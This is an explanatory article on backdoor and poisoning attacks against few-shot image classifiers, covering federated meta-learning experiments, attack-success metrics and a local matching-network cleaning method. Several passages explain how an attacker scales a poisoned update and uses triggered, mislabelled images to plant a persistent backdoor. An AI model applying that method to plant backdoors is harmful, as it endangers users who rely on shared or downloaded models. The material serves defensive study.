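# Cleaning backdoors and poisoned data out of few-shot learners by local fine-tuning

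## What is a few-shot learner, and how can it be poisoned?

A few-shot learner is a machine-learning model designed to learn a new classification task from only a few labelled examples of each class. Ordinary image classifiers need far more. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives thousands of labelled images per new class as typical, even for a network already trained on a large general collection. Nobody has thousands of images of a rare disease or an uncommon species. The few-shot approach therefore moves most of the learning to an earlier stage. Someone with more data and hardware trains a model on many other classes, and the user then adapts it to their own.

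This division of labour creates a security problem, because the user did not train the model and usually cannot check what went into it. They may not have collected all of their few examples either. An attacker who tampers with the model or the examples can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a certain pattern appears in the input. The practical question is whether the user can remove the backdoor on their own machine with the few examples they have.

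Suppose a household wants a door camera to recognise its five residents and has five photographs of each. The 25 labelled photographs form the support set, the examples from which the learner adapts. Each face that later appears at the door is a query, an unlabelled image that the adapted model must assign to one of the five names. Researchers call this a 5-way 5-shot task. An N-way K-shot task has N classes and K labelled examples of each, so NK examples in all. The standard set-up has no "none of these" option, so the model also labels a stranger as one of the five residents, which matters when measuring attacks.

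Training a network from scratch on 25 photographs would mostly teach it to memorise them. The usual remedy is meta-training, in which the model practises on many small tasks that resemble the one it will eventually face. For each practice task, or episode, the training program picks five classes at random from a large collection, then draws five images of each as the support set and further images of the same classes as queries. The model adapts to the support set, and the program then adjusts the weights to reduce its errors on the queries. Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, justified the procedure on the principle that training conditions should match test conditions. Chen and colleagues ran 40,000 such episodes for 5-shot tasks.

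Two image collections recur throughout this literature. Omniglot holds 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Mini-ImageNet holds 100 classes of everyday objects and animals, with 600 small colour photographs of each. Mini-ImageNet is much harder. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) proposed a model that got 99.7% of 5-way 5-shot queries right on Omniglot and 68.2% on mini-ImageNet. An accuracy of 60% on mini-ImageNet is therefore respectable for a small network of that period and not a sign of damage.

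### What changes when the learner adapts

Few-shot learners differ in how much of the model the support set can change, which affects what a user may be able to repair.

MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced, adapts every weight. Write θ for the weights the user receives, L for the error on the 25 photographs and α for a step size. One step of adaptation is then

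θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ),

which is ordinary gradient descent. What is unusual is how meta-training chooses θ. It looks for the starting point from which the error on fresh queries is low after the step, summed over many practice tasks. The optimiser therefore has to differentiate through its own gradient step, and that is expensive.

Reptile, introduced in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018), avoids this extra computation. It trains on one practice task for several steps, reaches some weights θ̃, and moves the starting point a fraction ε of the way towards them: θ ← θ + ε(θ̃ − θ). With a single step per task, this is the same as training on all the tasks pooled together. With several steps, Nichol and colleagues show by a series expansion that the update gains an extra term, which pushes the weights towards places where a step on one batch of a task's examples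 also reduces the error on another batch of the same task. In their toy case, the tasks are sine waves with random phases, which average out to zero. Pooled training therefore learns a flat line, while Reptile finds a starting point from which ten sampled points are enough to fit a particular wave closely. The founding backdoor experiments on few-shot learners used Reptile.

Baseline++, a method in the 2019 comparison by Chen and colleagues, trains a network on the large collection in the ordinary way, without episodes. It then freezes the feature extractor, the layers that turn an image x into a list of numbers f(x). For the new task it trains only a new classifier on top, with one weight vector w for each class. A class's score is the cosine of the angle between the image's features and that class's vector, f(x)·w / (‖f(x)‖‖w‖), and the classifier picks the class with the highest score.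 For the door camera, adaptation means fitting only five such vectors.

Prototypical networks and matching networks need not change any of the model's weights. A prototypical network averages the features of each resident's five photographs into one point, the prototype, and gives a query the name of the nearest prototype. A matching network keeps all 25 photographs and compares the query with each one. It then converts the similarities into weights that sum to one and takes the weighted sum of the labels. With only one photograph per person, the two methods are equivalent. In both cases, everything the model has learned about the household is stored in the examples, so deleting the photographs returns the model to the state it arrived in.

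These categories overlap in practice. Vinyals and colleagues also fine-tuned their matching network on the support set, which raised its 5-shot accuracy on mini-ImageNet from 56.2% to 58.0%. Other learners use a second network that takes the support set as input and outputs a small number of adjustments to the feature extractor.

Adaptation can only repair the parts of the model it changes. If an attacker has trained the feature extractor to place every face under a certain hat next to one resident's face, neither Baseline++ nor a prototypical network can fix this, because both leave the extractor unchanged. Baseline++ does discard the old classifier, so it would remove a backdoor that was only there. MAML and Reptile update all the weights, but meta-training chooses their starting point so that a few small steps suffice, and the adapted weights may end up close to the infected ones.

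### Poisoning, evasion and backdoors

Data poisoning means altering the data from which a model learns, and attackers can do it with different goals. *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* (Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner, 2022) studies an attacker who wants the adapted classifier to be useless on every class. *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* (Tan, Chong and colleagues, 2021) studies one who targets a single class, so that the camera stops recognising one resident. Both attacks cause errors on ordinary inputs, which an attentive user would notice, so neither is a backdoor.

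*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), describes a backdoor as a hidden association that stays dormant until a trigger appears in the input. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. The trigger can be a small patch, a faint pattern blended over the whole image, a slight warp, or a natural object such as glasses. The classic attack, BadNets, stamps a patch on a few training images and changes their labels to the attacker's target class. Other attacks keep the labels correct and alter the images too subtly for a person looking through the data to notice.

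This differs from evasion, in which the attacker leaves the training alone and tampers with one query. An intruder who wants to get past the door camera takes a particular photograph of herself and computes a faint disturbance δ that makes the adapted model misclassify it. The disturbance usually works only for that photograph and that model, so a new photograph needs a new disturbance. A backdoor takes more work to set up but almost none to reuse. In the celebrity-face experiments of *Defending against Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Federated Meta-learning* (Chen, Babakniya and colleagues, 2022, a different group from the one behind Baseline++), the trigger is a black cowboy hat. The attack is meant to make the model identify a certain man as somebody else when he wears the hat, even in photographs that weren't used in the attack. Cleaning is worth the trouble because the trigger is reusable,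 and correcting one misclassified photograph achieves little if the hat still works.

Some attacks now called backdoors cannot be cleaned out of a model. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026), a paper about attacks on machine-learning models, notes that the vast majority of backdoors must be installed through poisoned training data, altered weights or a modified architecture. The paper then proposes an attack that alters neither data nor weights, so fine-tuning has no planted rule to erase.

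### Two ways in

A model can have an inherited backdoor, meaning one that was already there when the user received it. The 2022 experiments by Chen and colleagues concern one route, federated learning, in which many users train a shared model by sending weight changes to a central server while keeping their data local. One malicious participant can corrupt the model that everyone gets. Downloading a pretrained model is another route, and probably the more common one for a household or a small laboratory. Abbasi and colleagues list published feature extractors whose backdoors carry over to classifiers built on them. *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (2024), also a survey, describes how Carlini and colleagues poisoned the training pairs of CLIP, a model that links images with text, which compromised other tasks that relied on it.

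*Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) reports that attacks on CLIP-type models usually target the feature space rather than the final answer. They map triggered inputs to a region that the attacker controls, so the backdoor can persist across later tasks and fine-tuning, often with no loss of ordinary performance.

The other way to poison a few-shot learner is to alter some of the images, texts or labels in the user's support set. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?*, assume that the pretrained model is sound, because users can take it from an official source, and that the danger lies in the examples, because users short of trustworthy images will accept doubtful ones. The point about examples is convincing. Assuming a sound model is fair for a careful user with a reputable supplier, but the cases above make it hard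 to take for granted. A small support set also makes it harder for an attacker to go unnoticed, since one mislabelled photograph per class in a 5-way 5-shot task is 20% of the data, and a user can look through all 25 photographs in a minute.

These two entry points call for different repairs. Against an inherited backdoor, the user can train the model further on their own examples, which are the one thing the attacker has not touched, and this may overwrite the planted rule. If the support set is poisoned, further training on it reinforces the rule, so the user needs to find the bad photographs or limit how much any one of them can do. A prototypical network already has a modest limit. Its prototype is an average, so altering one photograph among five moves the prototype by a fifth of the distance that the photograph's own features moved, which is still a lot if the attacker can move the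 features far.

A poisoned support set is easier to recover from than an inherited backdoor. It leaves the model the user received intact, so a user who identifies the bad photograph can remove it and adapt the original weights again. A user who inherits a backdoor has no clean copy to go back to.

A few-shot learner can have an inherited backdoor and poisoned photographs at the same time, and the treatments conflict. Fine-tuning for a long time to remove the backdoor gives any poisoned photograph more influence, while discarding every photograph that looks slightly odd leaves fewer examples for removing the backdoor. A claim that fine-tuning "removes backdoors" therefore means little without knowing which the experimenters assumed was clean, the model or the examples.

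### Measuring an attack and its removal

Two measures appear in nearly every experiment. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs, without a trigger, that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. In the notation of Abbasi and colleagues, with f for the model, T(x) for input x with the trigger added, y for the correct label and t for the target class:

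clean accuracy = Pr[ f(x) = y ]

attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t ]

An attacker wants both the attack success rate and clean accuracy to be high. To fully clean the model, the defender must lower the attack success rate while preserving clean accuracy.

Each measure depends on which images are counted. Chen and colleagues report clean accuracy separately for tasks built from the meta-training classes and tasks built from classes the model has never seen. They also report attack success separately for the triggered images the attacker trained on and triggered images held back from training. The held-back figure is a better measure of the threat, because an intruder wearing the hat at the door will appear in a new photograph.

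A model can have a low attack success rate simply because it is broken. In a five-class task, a model that ignores its input and picks a name at random assigns one in five triggered images to the target, on average. Its attack success rate of 20% makes it look clean, but its clean accuracy is also 20%, so it is useless. A model that gives every face the same non-target name has an attack success rate of zero. Any method that adds noise to the weights or trains them aggressively can lower the attack success rate by damaging the model, so the rate is meaningful only alongside clean accuracy.

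A model can also produce a rate of about 20% without guessing. Suppose the triggered photographs show a man who is not one of the five residents. There is no correct answer, but the model must still label him as one of the five. If he resembles the target no more than the other four, a sound model will label him as the target about one time in five, averaged over many tasks. In this sense, Chen and colleagues describe a rate near 20% as comparable to random assignment. An impostor who looks like the target will score above 20% even with no backdoor present, and one whose sex differs from the target's may well score below it.

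If the man is one of the five, a sound model should classify him correctly, and the attack success rate should fall towards the rate at which the model ordinarily confuses him with the target. In that case 20% may still be too high, since Chen and colleagues put the rate before any attack at about 10% on mini-ImageNet with the backdoored class among the five. The attack success rate also depends on which images are counted. If the triggered test images include photographs of the target class, a flawless model with no backdoor correctly assigns all of those to the target and so scores 20% in a balanced five-class test, whereas it scores zero if those photographs are left out.

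The most informative comparison is therefore with the same images on a model that never had the backdoor. Even that comparison is imprecise with small samples. With 25 triggered queries, guessing yields five hits on average, but anything from one to nine would not be unusual, which is a rate between 4% and 36%. Chen and colleagues average over 40 or 50 tasks to reduce this variation. A household cannot do the same for its own camera, and only someone who knows the trigger can measure attack success at all.

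### What makes a defence local

A defence is local if the user can carry it out with the received model and their own data. The term comes from federated learning, where most defences let the central server inspect the weight changes each participant sends and discard the suspicious ones. But weight changes can reveal the data behind them, sometimes well enough for an outsider to reconstruct training images, so inspecting them weakens the privacy that drew people to federated learning. Chen and colleagues therefore looked for a defence in which no third party examines a participant's weight changes.

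The same condition applies to someone who has downloaded a model from a public repository. They have no access to the supplier's training data, no uninfected copy for comparison and no knowledge of the trigger. They can fine-tune the model locally, which means training it further on their own examples after it has arrived. They can also change how the model reaches its decision, or disturb the received weights before training begins. The condition doesn't specify how much data the user has. A hospital department with an archive could therefore use a local method that needs several hundred clean images, but the household with 25 photographs could not.

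## Does adapting an infected model to clean examples remove the backdoor?

There was good reason to expect adaptation to remove the backdoor. In ordinary federated learning, all users train one model for the same classes, so a backdoor can tie the trigger to an output that stands for the same class for every user. In a few-shot learner, the class each output stands for depends on the user's support set. The first of its five outputs may stand for an arctic fox in one task and a sailing boat in the next, so a rule that links the trigger to that output should be useless in most tasks. MAML and Reptile also change every weight when they adapt, and meta-training has prepared those weights to change quickly.

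Chen, Golubchik and Paolieri (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks on Federated Meta-Learning*, found that adapting an infected model to clean examples did not remove the backdoor on Omniglot or mini-ImageNet. In 2022, they and Babakniya found the same after adding CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of some 10,000 celebrities. An attacker who contributed to the shared model only once left a backdoor that worked after normal adaptation and after ten times as much. It still worked, though less often, after as many as 100 further rounds of honest training.

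### One poisoned contribution

Federated meta-learning proceeds in rounds. The server sends the current weights θ to some of the users, and each of them runs Reptile on their own data, with five episodes in each meta-training step. After many such steps, user i has new weights θᵢ and returns only the difference, uᵢ = θᵢ − θ. The server adds up the differences to get the next shared model:

θ_new = θ + Σ αᵢuᵢ

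The factor αᵢ can give users with more data a greater say.

In the basic design there were four users, one of them the attacker, and the server combined three users' updates in each round. The honest users first trained the model without the attacker until it was about as accurate as such networks got at the time. The server then selected the attacker exactly once. The attacker ran Reptile like everyone else, but on doctored tasks. Each task held four random classes and the target class, and some of the images labelled as the target were really triggered images of a different class, the backdoor class. The remaining examples were honest, which kept the model's ordinary accuracy up. Before sending the result, the attacker multiplied it by three:

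u_attacker = 3(θ_attacker − θ)

Multiplying the attacker's update by three cancels the averaging. If the three updates count equally, each α is 1/3, and the new shared model is the attacker's own model plus a third of each honest update, so the other users in effect receive a model that the attacker trained. The attacker also trained for much longer than anyone else. It ran 50,000 meta-training steps on Omniglot, compared with 1,000 per round for an honest user, and 150,000 on mini-ImageNet, compared with 100.

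This attacker is powerful, but the attack succeeds only if the target is one of the classes in the victim's task and someone then shows the model a triggered image of the backdoor class. To fool the door camera, the attacker would need photographs of a resident in advance. Chen and colleagues suggest that the attacker could collect these online and plant several targets at once to improve the odds.

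On Omniglot, the target was one handwritten character and the backdoor classes were four others, with five doctored drawings of each. On mini-ImageNet, the trigger was meant to make the model classify a yawl (a small sailing boat) as an arctic fox. The attacker trained on 100 triggered yawl images, and the experimenters held back another 50 for testing. For CelebA, the attacker had 78 photographs of the man in the cowboy hat and the experimenters held back 12, so the held-back rate for faces is based on 12 photographs of one man.

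The network was small even for its time, with four convolutional layers of 64 filters each and a final layer that produced the class scores. To measure the attack, the experimenters drew 5-way 5-shot tasks from the meta-training classes, always including the target class. They fine-tuned the model for 50 gradient steps on clean support images, then tested it on triggered ones. So even the rates measured immediately after the attack come from a model that had already adapted to clean examples in the normal way.

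When the user had never seen the backdoor class, the adapted model assigned 78% of the attacker's own triggered images to the target on Omniglot, 74% on mini-ImageNet and 98% on CelebA. On held-back triggered images, the rates were 77%, 55% and 90%. The gap on mini-ImageNet suggests that the model had partly memorised the attacker's 100 boat images, while the near-equal rates on Omniglot suggest that it had learned a rule that works just as well on new drawings.

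Clean accuracy on classes outside meta-training was a poor indicator of the backdoor. It stayed above 98% on Omniglot and around 85% on CelebA. On mini-ImageNet it fell from 60% to 50%, a drop noticeable to someone who has tested the earlier model. A user who downloads only the infected version could assume the network is just mediocre.

### More rounds of honest training

Chen and colleagues then had the honest users continue training the shared model, without selecting the attacker again. They ran 50 more rounds on Omniglot and 100 on the other two datasets, in three versions that differed in the honest users' exposure to the backdoor class. In the first, the users had no images of the class. In the second, they had correctly labelled images of it during meta-training. In the third, the class was also one of the five in the user's own task, with correct labels in the support set. The honest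 users' images of the class did not contain the trigger.

The table gives the attack success rate with four users. The first number in each cell is for triggered images the attacker trained on, and the second is for triggered images held back from training.

| Dataset | What honest users had seen of the backdoor class | Just after the attack | After further honest training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | Nothing | 78% / 77% | 50% / 50% |
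| Omniglot | Images in meta-training | 92% / 83% | 50% / 50% |
| Omniglot | Images in the support set too | 90% / 75% | 40% / 40% |
| mini-ImageNet | Nothing | 74% / 55% | 68% / 48% |
| mini-ImageNet | Images in meta-training | 76% / 50% | 69% / 42% |
| mini-ImageNet | Images in the support set too | 65% / 32% | 55% / 25% |
| CelebA | Nothing | 98% / 90% | 73% / 67% |
| CelebA | Images in meta-training | 98% / 84% | 83% / 74% |
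| CelebA | Images in the support set too | 95% / 76% | 69% / 60% |

Honest training weakens the backdoor, but slowly. When honest users had never seen the backdoor class, the held-back rate fell by 27 points on Omniglot, 23 on CelebA and only 7 on mini-ImageNet. The small fall on mini-ImageNet may be partly due to how little honest training there was. Three honest users at 100 steps per round ran about 30,000 steps in 100 rounds, a fifth of what the attacker ran for a single contribution. On Omniglot, the honest users ran about 150,000 steps to the attacker's 50,000, and half the triggered drawings still fooled the model. Chen and colleagues (2020) estimated that complete removal might take hundreds of rounds in which the server never picks an attacker, which no single user can arrange.

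Including the backdoor class in meta-training did not consistently protect the model. On Omniglot, the attack was initially more successful against a model that had learned the correct labels beforehand. Correct labels in the support set helped more, particularly on mini-ImageNet, where the held-back rate just after the attack was 32% instead of 55%. After 100 more rounds the rate was 25%, still well above the roughly 10% expected without a backdoor when the boat is one of the five options.

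For the door camera, this third version means the man in the cowboy hat is one of the five registered people, with five photographs of him not wearing it. We can learn little from it about an intruder the household has never photographed.

The differences between neighbouring rows are not very precise. The 2020 paper and the 2022 article describe the same design but report different results for tasks with correctly labelled backdoor-class images. The 2020 paper reports 62% on held-back Omniglot drawings and 80% on the attacker's own mini-ImageNet images, while the 2022 article reports 75% and 65%. A five-point difference in this table is therefore weak evidence, but the main result doesn't depend on differences that small.

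Adding more users didn't dilute the attack either. With eight users on CelebA who hadn't seen the backdoor class in meta-training, the held-back rate was 90% just after the attack and still 70% after 100 rounds. When the users had seen the class, the rate fell from 90% to 86%.

### Ten times as many fine-tuning steps

A user cannot make other people train the shared model for another 100 rounds, but can train their own copy for longer. In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues stopped meta-training right after the attack, then gave each honest user 500 fine-tuning steps on correctly labelled examples instead of the usual 50, with the same learning rate (step size).

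With no backdoor-class images in the support set, the extra steps did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. On Omniglot, the attack success rate stayed above 80% for every user, while clean accuracy was above 99% on both familiar and new classes. On mini-ImageNet, the attack success rate was about 75% for the attacker's own images and 50% for held-back ones. On CelebA, it was 100% and 92%.

Long fine-tuning may even have reduced accuracy on faces. Accuracy on people outside meta-training was 74% after 500 steps, compared with around 85% in the first experiment. Five photographs per person are easy to overfit, so the extra training may have taught the model to recognize the particular pictures rather than the faces. Accuracy on people from the meta-training set was 86%.

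Tripling the number of photographs from 25 to 75 (15 shots instead of 5) improved accuracy more than it reduced the attack success rate. Accuracy rose to 87% on new people and 90% on familiar people. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 87% on the attacker's own photographs, and from 92% to 85% on held-back ones. Chen and colleagues call this no substantial effect, which is fair for anyone relying on the lock, since an intruder still gets in about six times out of seven. However, the attack success rate did fall, and a comparison of two sample sizes cannot show what several hundred photographs would do.

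Correctly labelled images of the backdoor class again helped somewhat. On mini-ImageNet, they lowered the attack success rate by about 20 points and raised main-task accuracy by about 5. On CelebA, they lowered the held-back rate by about 10 points with 5 shots, about 5 with 15 shots, and about 3 in the version with eight users.

The Omniglot result is ambiguous. The 2022 article describes a slight initial drop followed by a gradual reduction, "≈10% after 500 iterations", which could mean a fall *by* ten points or a fall *to* 10%. The second reading would mean that correct labels nearly removed the backdoor. The first is more likely, because the article concludes from these results, Omniglot included, that the presence of backdoor classes has "limited influence on attack accuracy", which would be an odd summary of a drop from above 80% to 10%. The 2020 paper also reports that, in the same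 test, the attack stayed strong for one of the three honest users and weakened for the other two. It attributes the difference to how the examples happened to be split among the users.

Fine-tuning with larger steps can remove much of the backdoor, which taking more steps cannot, but it also makes the model less accurate on new characters. In the 2020 paper, Chen and colleagues repeated the Omniglot test with higher learning rates. At 10 times the original rate, the attack success rate fell from above 80% to as low as 30%, and accuracy on new characters fell from 99% to about 65%. At 50 times the original rate, attack success fell to as low as 20% and accuracy on new characters to about 40%. Accuracy on familiar characters held up much better, at 92% to 96% with the smaller increase and about 85% with the larger. The training had therefore damaged the general features that make the model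 a useful few-shot learner, and weakened the backdoor in the process. Because of this trade-off, Chen and colleagues tried a different repair based on matching networks. Other researchers have since looked for more precise ways to fine-tune.

### Why clean examples can leave the trigger alone

A classifier with only two input features is enough to show how a backdoor can survive any amount of clean data. Suppose it has to decide whether an image shows the target. The first feature, x₁, is the ordinary evidence, equal to 1 for an image of the target and −1 for anything else. The second, x₂, is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. The score is

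s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and a positive score means "target".

Suppose the infected weights are w = (2, 6). A clean image of the target, (1, 0), scores 2, and a clean image of anything else, (−1, 0), scores −2. The classifier labels both correctly, so its clean accuracy is perfect. A triggered image of something else, (−1, 1), scores −2 + 6 = 4, so the classifier labels it as the target.

The user now fine-tunes on clean examples. Write y = 1 for the target and y = −1 for everything else, and use the standard logistic loss, L = log(1 + e^(−ys)). The gradient on each weight is

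∂L/∂wⱼ = −y xⱼ / (1 + e^(ys)).

The gradient on a weight is proportional to the feature it multiplies. In clean data x₂ is always 0, so the gradient on w₂ is zero, and w₂ stays at 6 however many clean examples the user has. Training changes only w₁. If w₁ rises from 2 to 3, the triggered image scores −3 + 6 = 3 and is still classified as the target.

Longer training would eventually work in this example, because the ordinary evidence outweighs the trigger once w₁ exceeds 6. But the gradient on w₁ has size 1/(1 + e^(w₁)), which shrinks rapidly as the classifier grows more confident. With plain gradient descent and a step size of 0.1, w₁ needs about 140 steps to get from 2 to 3 and about 4,000 to get from 2 to 6. The user can't see this progress because clean accuracy is 100% throughout. Training with a higher learning rate needs fewer steps and does no harm in this tiny model.

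The example also suggests why correctly labelled images of the backdoor class only partly help. Photographs of the man without his hat have x₂ = 0, so they can strengthen the ordinary evidence that he isn't the target but cannot reduce w₂. A photograph of him *with* the hat, labelled with his own name, would change w₂ directly, but the user would have to know the trigger to think of taking one.

Deep networks differ from this picture because the trigger has no input and weight of its own. The network has to detect it with filters that also respond to ordinary images. A filter that reacts to the brim of a black hat, for example, may also react to dark hair. Clean photographs therefore produce a gradient on the weights involved, and training may weaken the response to the trigger. But nothing in the training favours this, because the network can be just as accurate on clean images with the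 trigger still working. *DCInject* (Birhan, Wesego and colleagues, 2026), a paper on attacks against personalised models, names such accidental forgetting as one way in which local fine-tuning weakens visible triggers. It may also explain why the Omniglot rate fell from 77% to 50% under honest training.

The two-feature example does hold exactly for any unit in a deep network that is active only on triggered images. Units in these networks output zero whenever their input is negative, so if a unit's input is negative on every clean image, clean data produces no gradient on the weights leading into or out of it, just as with w₂. Such units are less likely in the four-layer network, which rescales each filter's output around the average of the current batch before setting negative values to zero, so some clean images usually activate the filter. Weight decay, a common addition to training that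 shrinks every weight a little at each step, would also weaken such a backdoor, just as it would reduce w₂ in the example even with a gradient of zero.

The example also has a single fixed label, "target", whereas a few-shot learner works out from each support set which output belongs to which class. A backdoor that survives this is probably in the features, which place the man in the hat close to the targeted resident. The model will then give the man whatever output the support set assigns to that resident. Clean photographs of the resident therefore help the attacker, because the model uses them to decide how to label the triggered images, and the changing labels offer much less protection than they seemed to.

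### How far the result carries over

These experiments used one small architecture, one meta-learning algorithm and one kind of attack, with a single target class per dataset. Averaging the rates over many tasks doesn't show how much they would vary with another target class or trigger. The three honest users in the fine-tuning experiment aren't independent tests either, because they all started from the same infected model. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the experiment in federated meta-learning itself.

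The closest recent work is on personalised federated learning, in which users train a model together but each keeps a version fitted to their own data. Some methods use meta-learning, while others let each user keep some layers private or fine-tune the shared model locally. The classes are usually the same for every user, so the support set doesn't redefine the outputs, but the question of whether local training removes a backdoor is similar.

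Several of these papers report more hopeful results for adaptation than Chen and colleagues do. Fan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Bad-PFL*, report that existing federated attacks fail against personalised models because backdoors with hand-designed triggers tend not to survive personalisation. *BAPFL* (2025) finds that a standard backdoor attack has a consistently low success rate in prototype-based federated learning, where users coordinate through shared class prototypes. Lyu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Lurking in the shadows*, also find that personalisation can weaken a backdoor.

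All three papers then present an attack designed to avoid this problem. Lyu and colleagues optimise the trigger so that learning the backdoor and learning the main task change the weights in the same direction. In the two-feature example, the attacker drops the separate x₂ and looks for a trigger that relies on weights the user's own training will preserve. Fan and colleagues use features that occur naturally in the data. A low success rate for an old-fashioned patch is therefore only weak evidence that the model is safe from an attacker who expects the user to fine-tune.

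Giving each user a private classifier is not enough to remove the backdoor either. *You Can Backdoor Personalized Federated Learning* (2023) describes an attack that poisons only the shared feature extractor and adds noise to the attacker's classifier during training, so that the backdoor does not depend on any particular classifier. The attack succeeded 94% of the time on handwritten digits (MNIST), 81% on pictures of clothing and 59% on small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10).

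The newest figures, from Birhan and colleagues, don't necessarily contradict Fan and colleagues, because the attackers stayed active throughout training. Even the old BadNets patch succeeded 92% to 98% of the time in personalised models, across four image collections. The experiments used a ten-layer network and a scheme in which each user keeps private normalisation layers, which rescale the filters' outputs. Ten of the 100 users were attackers, and the server drew 10 users in each of 400 rounds, so on average one attacker took part in every round. Removing a backdoor that attackers keep renewing is harder than cleaning a model after they have left. The high rates show that this form of personalisation doesn't block a persistent attacker, but they don't show how long the patch would keep working once the poisoning stopped.

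## How does a local matching network clean the model?

Ordinary fine-tuning starts from the infected weights and the classifier that came with them, and clean examples may do little to change the parts of the model that respond to the trigger. In 2020 Chen and colleagues proposed a repair that users can run on their own machines. The user mixes the received weights with random ones, discards the received classifier, and has the model label new images by comparing them with those in the support set, as a matching network does. The 2022 article by Chen and colleagues added faces and further tests. The repair worked well on Omniglot, but it greatly reduced accuracy on mini-ImageNet and only halved the attack's success on faces.

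### The procedure

The user begins with a partial random reset. Write θ for the received weights and θg for a fresh set of random weights of the same shape. Chen and colleagues draw θg by Glorot initialisation, a standard way to start a new network, which uses small random values whose spread depends on the size of each layer. The new starting point is

θ′ = δθ + (1 − δ)θg

where δ lies between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the user keeps the received model as it is, and at δ = 0 they start again with a blank one. The main experiments use δ = 0.3, so the mix is 30% received weights and 70% random ones.

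Next, the user removes the final layer, which produced the class scores, and keeps only the feature extractor f. Baseline++ also discards the old classifier but then freezes the extractor, whereas this method continues training it.

To classify an image x, the model compares its features with those of each support photograph xₖ. If that photograph belongs to class l, the score is

c′(x, xₖ) = βₗ · cos( αₗ ⊙ f(x), f(xₖ) )

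The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The list αₗ holds one gate for each feature, a number from 0 to 1 that can turn the feature down or off. The scale βₗ stretches the cosine. A softmax then turns the scores into the weights that a matching network gives to the labels:

a(x, xₖ) = e^(c′(x, xₖ)) / Σⱼ e^(c′(x, xⱼ))

ŷ = Σₖ a(x, xₖ) yₖ

Each label yₖ is a list with a 1 for the right person and 0 for everyone else, so ŷ gives a probability for each resident.

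The gates and scales are new parameters that the user trains locally, so the attacker has had no chance to set them. They are few compared with the extractor's weights. With the 64-feature extractor that Vinyals and colleagues used on Omniglot, a five-class task would need 320 gates and five scales.

At each training step, the program picks a random photograph from the support set, predicts its label by comparison with the support set, and follows the gradient of the error. The 2022 article describes this training in two ways. In the printed algorithm, every step updates the extractor, the gates and the scales together. In the text, Chen and colleagues first train the gates and scales for a few steps with θ′ fixed, then train everything together. They don't compare the two versions, but the one in the text seems safer, because badly set gates and scales would otherwise produce misleading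 gradients for an extractor that the reset has just disturbed.

The printed algorithm also compares the chosen photograph with all 25 in the support set, including itself. Because a photograph always matches itself, training could reduce the error just by raising the scale, without the model learning anything about faces. Suppose the photograph's cosine with itself is 1 and its cosine with each of the other 24 is 0.9. The photograph then receives about 10% of the weight at a scale of 10 and about 86% at a scale of 50. Vinyals and colleagues avoid this by drawing their training queries separately from the support set. An implementation of the defence should probably leave the photograph out of its own comparison.

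The cleaning takes little computing time. In the 2020 experiments, 500 steps of fine-tuning on 40 tasks, with and without the backdoor class, took about 130 minutes on machines with one graphics card each, or under two minutes per run. Chen and colleagues don't time the matching version separately. It processes 25 or 26 images per step instead of 10, so it is probably slower, but still practical for a household with a suitable computer.

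### One prediction by hand

Suppose the support set has one photograph each of Ana, Ben and Carla, and the extractor produces two features. All the gates are fully open, and the scale is the same for everyone. A new photograph has features (0.8, 0.6). All the feature vectors have length 1, so the cosine between the new photograph and each support photograph is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. Ben's features are (0.6, 0.8), so his cosine is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

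| Support photograph | Features | Cosine with the query | Weight at β = 1 | Weight at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 33% | 16% |
| Ben | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 39% | 81% |
| Carla | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 27% | 2% |

At β = 1 the three exponentials are 2.23, 2.61 and 1.82, which add up to 6.66, so Ben's share is 2.61/6.66, or 39%. The model predicts Ben at both scales, but with high confidence only at the larger one.

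The scale β matters for training because the cosine can only range from 0 to 1, as the extractor's outputs here are never negative. Even if a query has a cosine of 1 with all five photographs of the right person and 0 with the other 20, a 5-way 5-shot model with β = 1 gives the right answer a probability of only 5e/(5e + 20), or 40%. Chen and colleagues met the same problem in the 2019 comparison that introduced Baseline++. They multiplied the cosine by a constant, and credited this change with improving on earlier results for matching networks. Their version reached 63.5% on 5-shot mini-ImageNet, against a previously reported 55.3%.

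The example also shows that the new classifier can stop a backdoor without any reset when the trigger only adds a feature that is absent from the support photographs. A third feature could respond only to the black cowboy hat, and it would be zero in all three support photographs. A visitor wearing the hat, with features (0.8, 0.6, 1), has the same products with Ana, Ben and Carla as before, because the hat feature is multiplied by zero each time. The extra feature makes the visitor's vector longer, which lowers all three cosines by the same factor, to 0.57, 0.68 and 0.42. Ben is still the best match, with 71% at β = 10. An ordinary classifier could have attached a large weight to the hat feature, but matching has no such weight.

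But suppose the attacker has trained the extractor so that the hat changes the visitor's ordinary features to (1, 0). The cosine with Ana's photograph is now 1, and the model identifies the visitor as Ana. Matching alone doesn't prevent this, because it correctly compares features that are already corrupted. A backdoor that survives the reshuffling of classes from task to task is probably of this kind, so the defence also has to change the extractor.

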